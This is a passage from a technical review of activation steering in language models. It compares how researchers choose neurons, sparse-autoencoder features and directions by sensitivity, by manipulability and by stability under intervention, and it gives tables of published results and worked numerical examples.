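| A | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, √2, −√2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A reversed | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Direction B moves probability from the third token to the second without changing the target's probability. A researcher who wanted to make the second token more likely would find B useful.

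These rates hold only for small doses. At a dose of 0.1, A raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 and B leaves it at just under 0.5. At a dose of 1, A raises it to 0.88, but B lowers it to 0.31. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so at larger doses the second token gains more probability than the third token loses, and the target loses the difference. Specifying the target therefore doesn't remove the need to test each unit at the dose that will be used.

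### How each factor limits an intervention

Shafran and Geva tested their decomposition on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each model. They used 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, and had GPT-4.1-mini complete 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's completions and never in the neutral ones. The steering direction for each concept was the average activation on its completions minus the average on the neutral ones (the difference in means).

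In the main experiment, they added these directions to the activations on 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They intervened at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability at the final position. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that a direction built from examples of a concept made the concept less likely. With all three factors low, the effect was close to zero.

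Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the product is an algebraic identity for very small movements. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds at the doses tested and that unfavourable cases are common, with exactly one factor low in 26% to 31% of the cases kept for the comparison.

Alignment can outweigh capacity even within a single prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at each position in turn and estimated how much this would change the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect was larger at "green", even though choosing by sensitivity would have meant picking the last position.

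Responsiveness limits what intervening on any unit can achieve. At doses that kept fluency at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 94.5% of the gain in token probability went to tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context rather than the choice of direction. In a given context, the researcher therefore can't produce many outputs without accepting broken text. The limit still leaves many tokens available, since 2.5% of a vocabulary can be hundreds or thousands of tokens.

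The researchers also used the signed product to decide where to steer. At each step of generation, they estimated the effect of intervening at every position so far and steered only the quarter with the highest estimates. Steering this quarter beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest estimates did 15.5% worse than random. On Mistral, for example, a combined score for concept and fluency was 0.40 for the highest quarter, 0.25 for a random one, and 0.22 for the lowest. This is good evidence for selecting by predicted outcome. It would be stronger with a comparison to positions chosen by capacity alone, which would show how much the target and the sign contributed.

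### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva found that an ordinary probe could pick many directions that have little or no effect on later layers. They estimated that a model's sensitivity at a typical position was spread over the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream.

Their remedy, the causal probe, is restricted to the sensitive part of the space. For each concept and layer, they averaged capacity over many contexts, found the 128 directions where it was greatest, and trained the probe using only combinations of those. They then steered text from 16 neutral openings with both kinds of probe and had a judge model score the results for concept and fluency. The causal probes raised the median steering score by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Median detection accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%.

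This result supports sensitivity at least as much as manipulability. The restriction uses capacity, which contains no information about the target. Only the labels on the probe's training data provide that information. So the experiment shows that removing insensitive directions helps, as advocates of a sensitivity screen would predict. The gain over ordinary probes is large mainly because ordinary probes steer badly, and the causal probes often did about as well as the difference in means, which is much simpler to compute.

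### Measuring success and coherence together

Researchers were already scoring methods by outcome before this decomposition appeared. In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues argued that interpretability methods should be judged by whether their features can control the model, and they proposed two measures. The intervention success rate is how often the intended feature appears in the output after the researcher raises it. The coherence–intervention trade-off is how much text quality falls as the success rate rises.

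Bhalla and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors with two methods called lenses. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that the model normally applies at the end, which gives a score for every token. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear transformation. The researchers built approximate inverses for both lenses so that they could, for example, raise the score of "coffee" and convert the result back into an activation.

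The main test used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, including chess, coffee and San Francisco. An intervention succeeded if the relevant word appeared in the output. A judge model rated coherence. When coherence stayed close to normal, success rates were about 0.5 for the logit lens and 0.6 for the tuned lens, and most of the other methods did considerably worse. The probes had classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy, but they needed much larger changes to the activations to achieve reasonable success.

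Coherence has to be measured alongside success because nonsense can easily count as success. One model steered towards religion wrote that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim", which a keyword detector would count as a success. On the models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods.

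The models were small and are now old (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B), and the main test suited the lenses, whose features are individual tokens. Bhalla and colleagues also tested religious language, gendered language and writing in French. None of the interpretability methods did consistently well on these, and the logit lens could not be used for French because no short list of tokens represents a language. The exact rankings of the methods matter less today than the practice of reporting success and coherence together, which later work has adopted.

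### Input features and output features

Researchers often select sparse-autoencoder features by how closely their activations track the behaviour of interest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests this practice with several steering methods and tasks, and finds that the features with the highest statistical scores give worse steering than other choices.

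Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that mainly detect patterns in the input from features that mainly affect which tokens the model produces. A feature that fires on a word may do little to make the model write it.

To tell them apart, they apply the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the proportion of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly which are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by a large fixed dose. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions and compute

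P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Unlike sensitivity, it gives a feature no credit for raising tokens outside the list.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores occurred mostly in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22, associated with "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

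Discarding features with low output scores improved steering, measured by the average number of listed tokens in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. This average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 with no filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 with only features scoring at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Depth explains only part of the gain, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8 before filtering.

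This test is somewhat circular because the score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, provides a more independent check. A judge model rates whether a response contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

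Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered results with the lower figures that AxBench reported for sparse autoencoders. Against their own unfiltered results, the gain is 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. The filter also works partly by excluding concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept, while the published scores for rival methods cover the full set. A fairer reading is that the output score identifies in advance which features are likely to fail. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, well above any of these methods.

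A feature can also have a high output score without producing its intended word. One feature's top listed token was "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The feature still scored high because "lenses" was further down the list. This happened mostly with features that also had high input scores. They tended to produce words that often appear with the intended word, rather than the word itself.

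### Searching for the outcome directly

The output score measures each feature separately. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) search for a set of units that together produce the desired output. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of an attention head's output, before the head's final linear transformation.

The aim is to make a model carry out a task, such as translating English words into French, when the prompt contains no worked examples. The method first records each neuron's average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The difference between the two averages sets the basic size of the intervention on that neuron. As in attribution patching, the method combines this difference with a gradient, modified to reduce noise, to estimate the intervention's effect on the correct answer's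 logit. The neurons with the largest positive estimates form the starting set. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts which neurons are in the set, and how strongly to intervene on each, to make the correct answers more probable. It uses the probability instead of the raw logit because raising the correct token's logit doesn't make that token more probable if all the other logits rise equally.

Ernst and colleagues went beyond this first-order estimate, and their results on the English–French task in Llama 3.2 (3B) show why. They sampled from the 16 neurons with the largest estimated positive effects and intervened on each sampled neuron separately. Some of these interventions lowered the logit of the correct word. When they intervened on pairs of neurons from different layers, the effects interacted, and the best dose differed between the two neurons. Testing each unit separately can therefore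 miss combinations that work, even if the test measures the outcome directly.

They evaluated the method on 12 tasks. Six are extractive, meaning the answer is in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list of words, and six are abstractive, meaning it isn't, such as naming a country's capital. The table gives average accuracy on test prompts. Function vectors, an established method, add one dense vector to the residual stream, here at the best layer for each task. The methods in the last two columns each intervene on 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available.

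| Model and task type | No intervention | Function vectors | First-order choice | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, abstractive | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3, abstractive | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3, abstractive | 0.01 | not applicable | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2, extractive | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3, extractive | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
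| Gemma 3, extractive | 0.12 | not applicable | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Optimising for the outcome clearly beats relying on the first-order estimate, but better selection may be only part of the reason. The optimised version gives each neuron its own dose, while the first-order version multiplies all 64 interventions by one shared factor. Ernst and colleagues don't report results for the first-order neurons with individual doses, so the effect of selection can't be separated from the effect of dosing. The choice of neurons also seems to matter less when there are more of them. When the number of neurons equals the dimension of the residual stream, the gap on abstractive tasks shrinks to 0.06 on Llama and 0.01 on Gemma, although on extractive tasks it stays at 0.14 or more for all three models.

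Only the first token of the answer counts in these tasks. To test longer text, the researchers used AxBench, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma-2 models. Their method performed about as well as recent dense steering methods when it used a similar number of neurons. The researchers then examined 150 concepts that 256-neuron interventions had steered successfully in the larger model. The same 81 neurons, roughly a third of a typical set, appeared in more than 80% of these interventions, so the differences between concepts had to come from the remaining neurons and the individual doses. A neuron can belong to a set that reliably produces an output without having any special connection to that output, so its membership does not establish what it represents.

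### Cost and overfitting

There are two practical objections to selecting units by the outcome of intervening on them. Testing every unit takes too much computation, and a researcher who tests enough units will find some that work only on the test prompts.

The amount of computation depends on how much of the outcome the researcher checks. Naming a target and keeping the sign adds almost none. The covariance in Shafran and Geva's formula is the gradient of the concept's probability multiplied by the direction of movement. One backward pass per context gives that gradient, and the researcher can then multiply it by any number of candidate directions at that point in the network. This takes no more work than ordinary attribution. Measuring capacity separately takes longer because it requires the change in every logit for each direction.

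Arad and colleagues' output score takes more compute, at one forward pass per feature. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the autoencoders they used have about 16,000 features each, so scoring every feature would take roughly 400,000 passes on a very short prompt. But the score requires no data about any particular concept, so a researcher could compute it once and reuse it for every later target. Outcome testing is slow because it requires generating text. Their generation test used 50 prompts and up to 20 tokens per prompt, or up to 1,000 steps for each feature at each dose.

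Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more computation than steering methods without repeated optimisation. They keep the computation manageable by starting from a first-order estimate, which serves as a quick screen before the search for the outcome. The optimiser can still bring in neurons that the estimate ranked too low, which a researcher who only tests a fixed shortlist cannot do.

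Overfitting is the more serious objection. Suppose a researcher generates 20 outputs while steering with each of 1,000 units that have no effect, and the target appears by chance in 10% of outputs. There is about a 90% chance that at least one unit will appear to succeed in 7 or more outputs, a rate of 35% or higher. On new prompts, its success rate would fall back to 10%. Testing more units would raise the highest success rate expected by chance.

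The usual protection is to select on some prompts and evaluate on others. Ernst and colleagues divided the examples for each task in half, optimised on one half and measured the accuracies in the table above on the other. Shafran and Geva chose the dose for each direction on some of their 16 sentence openings and scored it on the rest. The AxBench protocol that Ernst and colleagues followed uses only five instructions to set the dose and another five for the final score, but averaging over hundreds of concepts partly makes up for the small number.

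Selecting by sensitivity has the same problem. The attention heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose by patching were also much less effective at reducing sycophancy on new datasets. Any method that ranks many units on a small sample will favour some that scored well by chance.

Held-out prompts usually resemble the prompts used for selection. Ernst and colleagues' test prompts contain new words but come from the same datasets and take the same form. High accuracy on them rules out luck as the explanation, but it gives little assurance about accuracy on prompts with different wording, in longer conversations or at other doses.

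## The case for requiring stability under intervention

A unit may pass a test of sensitivity or manipulability only because of the particular prompts, dose and kind of intervention the researcher used. Other choices might have produced a much smaller effect, or the opposite one. Researchers who require stability under intervention accept a unit only if its effect persists when these conditions change. When they find one large effect, they test the unit further before deciding whether to choose it.

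The requirement matters most when an intervention has to work on untested inputs. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering models towards a chosen language, acknowledges that earlier researchers found language-specific neurons and used them to switch a model's output language. It claims reproducible control as its contribution, so it ties each intervention to one exact version of the model and tokenizer, requires tests of necessity and sufficiency, and checks the resulting language with two separate measures.

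### Two units with the same average effect

Suppose a researcher applies the same intervention to two units in five contexts and records the change in the margin each time. Sign agreement is the share of contexts in which the effect has the same sign as the mean effect.

| Unit | Effects in contexts 1 to 5 | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, −3, 4, −4 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3/5 |
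| B | 1, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5/5 |

Ranking by mean absolute effect puts A far ahead, and ranking by mean effect gives a tie. Sign agreement favours B.

Which unit is more useful depends on where the margin starts. If it starts at −0.5 in every context, B makes it positive in all five and A in only three. If it starts at −2, A still succeeds in three contexts and B in none, but the researcher can raise the dose. If the effects grow in proportion to the dose, tripling it gives B effects of between 2.4 and 3.6, enough to make the margin positive in every context. Tripling the dose for A moves the margin further from the target in the two contexts where A fails, and reversing the intervention only swaps the successes and failures. Real effects may not grow in proportion, and the model's text may become incoherent before the dose has tripled, so B still needs testing at the higher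 dose.

### Reporting sensitivity and control separately

The closest published statement of this position seems to be a paper on models that take both images and text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, propose a "controllability profile" with four separate measurements:

- representation-level detectability, or whether a probe can recover the property of interest;
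- cross-modal specificity, or whether the signal depends on the combination of image and text and not on one of them alone;
- intervention sensitivity, or whether editing a unit changes a stated internal signal or the generated output; and
- benign-preserving selectivity, or whether the same edit avoids broad damage on ordinary inputs.

They also want researchers to declare the probe, the unit, the operation, the target, the measure of side effects and a "validated operating range" for the intervention. They require the signal to change in a reproducible direction, although they do not list stability as a fifth measurement. They insist that researchers measure whether an effect persists on different inputs rather than assume it does.

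Park and colleagues tried the profile on two models, using an internal signal for harmful meaning that arises from an image and a text together. Both models were sensitive to edits. In one, edits within a narrow range could lower the signal without affecting how the model processed ordinary inputs. In the other, small edits lowered the signal, but it returned under larger ones, and none of the operations they tried gave selective control. A researcher who had tested only small edits on the second model would have overestimated how controllable its signal was. The two models differ in training and purpose, so the comparison does not explain why their profiles differ.

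### Woodward's three characteristics of causes

Philosophers of causation have a more general version of the requirement. James Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2009; published in a journal in 2010) describes three ways in which causal relationships differ.

A relationship is stable to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. Striking a match lights it in ordinary air but not where oxygen is scarce, so that relationship is stable only across a limited range of conditions. A cause is proportional to its effect when changes in one correspond to changes in the other and neither is described in irrelevant detail. A cause can be specific either because it gives fine-grained control over its effect or because it comes close to the ideal of one cause with one effect.

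All three have counterparts in a neural network. The background conditions for a unit include the context and the activations of all the other units. Proportionality concerns the size of the unit. A single neuron is too small if ten neurons must act together to produce the effect, and a whole layer is too large if most of it is irrelevant. The one-cause-one-effect sense of specificity corresponds to selectivity.

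The vocabulary can mislead. Woodward (2006) calls a causal claim "sensitive" when it would fail under changed circumstances, which means that it has low stability, whereas interpretability researchers call a unit sensitive when its effect is large. Causal statistics has its own definition of "intervention stable", which *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) uses. If a set of variables S is intervention stable for a group of actions, then the outcome Y has the same distribution given S under any two of those actions, a and b:

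p(yᵃ | x_S) = p(yᵇ | x_S)

Stability under intervention guarantees that a prediction of Y from S remains valid whichever action someone takes. It does not require any unit to have a persistent effect.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists distinguish permissive causes, which release a process that a system can already carry out, from instructive causes, which determine what the process produces. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) describes a famous experiment from 1924, in which Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and obtained an embryo with two heads. Biologists first thought that the transplanted cells directed the growth of the second head, but later experiments showed that the surrounding cells already had this capacity and that the transplant only triggered it.

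Calcott quotes Woodward's suggestion that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones, and examines it using Woodward's example of a radio with an on–off switch and a dial that selects one of eight stations. Calcott measures specificity as the mutual information, in bits, between an experimenter's settings of a cause and the outcome. When both controls are set at random, the dial's specificity is 1.5 bits and the switch's is 1 bit. With four stations, both would be 1 bit, and with 32, the dial's would be 2.5 bits.

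These averages don't show that the dial, though the more specific cause, is less stable than the switch. The switch affects what the listener hears at every position of the dial, but the dial has 3 bits of control when the radio is on and none when it is off.

Calcott concludes that comparing two specificity scores does not capture the biologists' distinction between permissive and instructive causes. He proposes measuring how much control one cause has over the effect under each setting of a background cause, and then how much the background cause controls that relationship. A reply, *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019), argues that a direct comparison can work if it uses a separate measure for each of Woodward's two senses of specificity.

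In the earlier example with the margin a · b, the gate a is a permissive cause and the content b is an instructive one. Whether a permissive unit is stable depends on which outcome the researcher specifies. Opening the gate reliably strengthens the model's existing preference, but it does not reliably strengthen the preference for the output the researcher chose.

Some permissive units do give reliable control. Liu describes a "routing gate", a single neuron that, at a calibrated dose, switched a model from English to fluent, on-topic Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Another neuron made a model multiply where it would have added, so that 3 and 4 gave 12. The rest of the network supplies the Chinese words and the product, much as the salamander's own cells grew the second head. A stability requirement therefore does not exclude switches, which are enough for a researcher who only needs to choose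 between two modes.

### Five kinds of stability

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a network's activations and output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Results vary when researchers sample different inputs and interventions. Any stability figure therefore describes the conditions they sampled, and they need to state what they varied.

| Kind of stability | What the researcher varies | Measure |
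|---|---|---|
| Across contexts | The input and any text generated so far | Share of contexts in which the effect has the sign of the mean effect |
| Across doses | The size of the intervention | Rank correlation between dose and outcome |
| Across kinds of intervention | The operation, such as raising, lowering or patching | Share of operations whose effect has the expected sign |
| Across rephrasings and new tasks | The wording or the task, with the unit and dose fixed | Gain on the new prompts divided by gain on the original ones |
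| Rank stability | The data from which a method selects units | Overlap between the top k units on two samples |

#### Contexts

If eᵢ is the effect in context i, ē is the mean effect and n is the number of contexts, then

sign agreement = (number of contexts where sign(eᵢ) = sign(ē)) / n

Small samples inflate this measure. If a unit's effects are all the same size but have random signs, sign agreement over five contexts averages 69%, and one such unit in 16 agrees perfectly. Even the language neuron's 12 successes in 12 prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

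The contexts must also differ from one another. Shafran and Geva found that a model is sensitive to a small set of directions that changes with the context, so a direction with a strong effect on one kind of text may have almost none on another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) accordingly measures each feature over a mixed set of contexts and defines both a signed and an absolute version of stability. The signed version is the relevant one for control.

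#### Doses

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the doses and the outcomes with their ranks and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if every increase in dose raises the outcome and −1 if every increase lowers it. Suppose doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce margins of −1, 1, 3 and 0. The margins have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the correlation is only 0.4 because the largest dose undoes most of the gain.

A researcher also needs to know the shape of the curve, which the correlation does not capture. *SALVE* (2025) plots how an image classifier's accuracy on each class changes as the researchers suppress the feature most important to that class. The curves have a characteristic shape, but the dose at which suppression takes effect varies by class, so one dose would not suit them all. As the researchers weakened the feature for "church", the model's confidence spread over the other classes. Suppression could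 thus remove an answer predictably without determining which answer replaced it.

Liu measured a window of usable doses for each of eleven neurons or groups of neurons. Outside that window, the text may no longer be coherent, so a rank correlation over those doses provides little evidence about control. It makes sense to find the window first and then measure the correlation within it.

#### Kinds of intervention

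Before testing, the researcher writes down which way each operation should move the output. For example, raising a unit and lowering it should have opposite effects. The score is the share of operations that move the output in the predicted direction.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a test of this kind on features associated with helpful or harmful replies. Raising and lowering both groups gave four conditions. The win rate was 62.5% and 62.9% in the two conditions where it should have been high, and 35.0% and 35.7% in the two where it should have been low. With features from a standard type of sparse autoencoder, raising the helpful group gave a win rate of only 26%.

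Other directions fail the test. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered attention heads to improve a model's answers to reasoning problems. It used validation data to decide whether to add or subtract each direction, then tried the opposite sign on 512 test problems. Neither sign did consistently better.

Sometimes the operation causes the reversal. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, so clamping it to 5 raises a natural activation of 2 but lowers one of 8. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* avoids this by adding the same amount of the feature's direction in every context. An operation can also push a network into states it does not reach on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that these states can activate hidden pathways and cause dormant changes in behaviour.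 If several operations produce the same effect, a hidden pathway is less likely to be the cause, though it still could be.

A missing effect is less serious than a reversed one. If a unit has already reached the flat part of its response, raising it has no effect, but zeroing it still lowers the margin. This limits what the researcher can do with the unit but does not make the direction of its effect unpredictable.

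#### Rephrasings and new tasks

Here the researcher fixes the unit and the dose on one set of prompts, then repeats the test with different wording or on a related task. A simple measure is

retention = (steered − unsteered success on new prompts) / (steered − unsteered success on original prompts)

If steering raises success from 10% to 70% on the original prompts and from 10% to 40% on reworded ones, retention is 30/60, or 0.5.

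*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) shows how features can have a larger effect without being more stable. It compares selected sparse-autoencoder features with randomly chosen active ones on multiple-choice questions. Intervening on the selected features changed the margin by 0.041 more on average (interval 0.014 to 0.067) and corrected slightly more wrong answers. But when the researchers reordered the answer options or changed the question template, they could not detect a difference in sign agreement between the two groups. After they adjusted for intervention size and context, even the difference in margin remained clear at only one of the intervention positions.

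#### Rank stability

Rank stability describes the selection method and not the units. To measure it, a researcher runs the method on two samples of data and computes

overlap = (number of units in both top-k lists) / k

The five-context example shows that high rank stability doesn't guarantee a good choice. A's smallest absolute effect is 3 and B's largest is 1.2, so ranking by mean absolute effect puts A first on any sample drawn from those contexts. The ranking is perfectly stable, but it always selects A, the unit whose effect reverses.

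Interventions can also have stable effects when the selected features change. In *SALVE*, retraining the sparse autoencoder could produce different features, but suppressing the dominant ones gave the same characteristic curves. Similarly, if two equally good units swap first place between samples, the method's rank stability falls, but neither unit is a worse target.

*Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an early test of this property. The researchers ran their method 1,000 times with different intervention values, and between 98% and 100% of the nodes it identified as important appeared every time. They varied only the intervention value, so the result does not establish that the nodes would do the same thing on other inputs. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses a related measure,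 "persistence", which is how often a method chooses the same targets when the limit on the number of targets changes. The paper states that persistent targets are not necessarily the best ones.

### A controllability score for a driving model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) combines several of these criteria in one number. The paper's model receives a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and the car's intended route. It proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the internal vector from which the model generates these trajectories.

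Of these features, 340 activated on at least one validation scene. For each one, the researchers took the 64 scenes where it was most active and raised it by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 times a scale derived from its usual activations. They recorded six statistics: sideways displacement, curvature, braking, acceleration, the gap between the two best trajectory scores, and the spread of the proposals. For each feature and statistic they then computed

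controllability = effect size × monotonicity × consistency × selectivity

The four factors are:

- effect size, the average change at the largest dose, divided by the statistic's standard deviation over the validation scenes, as an absolute value;
- monotonicity, the rank correlation between dose and statistic in each scene, averaged over the scenes, as an absolute value;
- consistency, the share of scenes in which the change has the same sign as the average change and the rank correlation in that direction exceeds 0.5; and
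- selectivity, the feature's effect size on this statistic divided by the sum of its effect sizes on all six.

The table gives the highest-scoring feature for five of the statistics, among features with a consistency of at least 0.5.

| Statistic | Effect size | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.715 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.481 |
| Curvature | 0.472 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.113 |
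| Sideways displacement | 0.431 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.330 |
| Gap between best scores | 3.028 | 0.959 | 0.828 | 0.599 | 1.440 |
| Spread of proposals | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.410 |

Of the 340 active features, 254 scored above 0.01 and 68 scored above 0.1. The lower threshold is lenient, because a feature with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 0.5 on each of the other factors would score 0.025. The higher threshold is more demanding, since even the best feature for curvature barely exceeds it.

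The score penalises reversals heavily. Suppose units A and B have equal selectivity and an effect size of 1.0 standard deviations, and each effect grows steadily with dose. B's monotonicity and consistency are both 1. A's rank correlations are 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, so its monotonicity is 0.2 and its consistency is 0.6. Before multiplying by selectivity, A scores 0.12 and B scores 1.0.

But when the score is a product, a large effect can make up for low consistency. Effect size has no upper limit, so a feature with an effect of 3 and a consistency of 0.3 scores higher than one with an effect of 0.5 and a consistency of 1 if the other factors are equal. A separate minimum for consistency is useful for this reason. The score also uses absolute values, so a feature that reliably reduces braking can score as well as one that reliably increases it. The researchers only raised features, and they decline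 to infer that lowering one would have the opposite effect. They also tested each feature where it was already most active, so a high score doesn't show what the feature does in scenes where it is normally inactive.

### The inert unit

One objection to choosing units by stability is that a unit that does nothing is perfectly stable, because its effect is zero in every context, at every dose and under every operation. The formulas also don't reliably exclude units that do almost nothing. A unit that adds 0.001 to the margin in each of the five contexts has a sign agreement of 5/5, and if its effect grows with dose, its rank correlation is 1.

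Philosophers have met a similar difficulty. In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) considers whether proportionality, stability and related criteria can identify the right level of explanation. She objects that accounts like Woodward's can recommend explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. A vague claim holds under many conditions because it rules out so little.

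The remedy is to require a minimum effect as well as stability. Ross lists minimal control, along with ideal control and greater control, among the criteria biologists use to select causes. In interpretability, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies a minimum before any steering. It first selects 300 features by how much more often they fire on relevant prompts, then discards those that barely shift the model's output when clamped. On Llama-3.1-8B all 300 features passed, but at one layer of Gemma-2-9B the final set contained only 75.

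A minimum on the size of the shift excludes inert units but admits units like A, as well as units that move probability between two irrelevant tokens. The minimum therefore has to apply in the direction that the researcher chose. Let s be 1 if the aim is to raise the margin and −1 if the aim is to lower it, and let τ be the smallest useful effect. Then

directed agreement = share of contexts in which s × eᵢ ≥ τ

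With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, A scores 3/5, B scores 5/5 and an inert unit scores 0. A sensible value for τ depends on the starting margin. If the margin starts at −2, τ must be slightly more than 2, and B fails until the researcher raises the dose. Researchers have begun to test whether units that pass such checks also give better control on new inputs.

Requiring a minimum effect does not help when almost any disturbance would move the output. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which zeroes selected neurons as part of a test for when a model can stop reasoning, handles this with matched random controls. If zeroing random neurons also moves the margin substantially, the method rejects that state of the model, even when the selected neurons move the margin much further. Suppose zeroing the selected neurons shifts the margin by 5 and zeroing random ones shifts it by 3. Subtracting the baseline would leave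 an apparently useful effect of 2, but the stricter rule discards the measurement, because a state this sensitive to random changes cannot show that the selected neurons have a specific effect.

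## How often the two criteria disagree in trained models

The choice of criterion would matter little if the units with the largest effects usually gave the best control. Most of the relevant studies select a few units by one measure and then try to control the output with them. They show how the two criteria disagree, but not how often. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to sample units at random from several models and score each one on both criteria.

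The question arose in work on editing facts. Causal tracing, the procedure in the Space Needle example, locates a fact by restoring activations. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether editing the weights at that location is a good way to change the fact. They found, as Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, that the locations causal tracing identifies do not predict where editing the weights will work.

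That result compares a change to activations with a change to weights, so some of the mismatch may come from using two different kinds of intervention. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of sign errors by intervening only on activations.

### One wrong sign in five models

Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions from five models to problems on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. Some were correct, and others contained an error like one Qwen-2.5-72B made while computing a determinant. It wrote a minus where a plus belonged, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers used 1,000 solutions to choose layers and directions, and fixed their predictions before scoring the other 2,253.

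The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and applied the logit lens at every layer. They treated the layer where the written sign had its largest margin over the other sign as the location of the decision. In every model and on both tasks, this margin peaked in the last quarter of the network for at least 70% of the clear errors. They then selected the late layers whose feed-forward blocks contributed most directly to the margin.

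To test control, they subtracted a "sign direction" at those layers, at doses of 1, 2 and 3, in solutions where the model had wrongly written a minus. The intervention succeeded if the plus became more likely than the minus. A random direction of the same size succeeded in 1 of 923 cases. The table gives the results at a dose of 3, for determinants unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Errors peaking in the last quarter | Wrong minus changed to plus | Wrong minus changed to plus, integration | Correct plus changed to minus |
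|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 0% |

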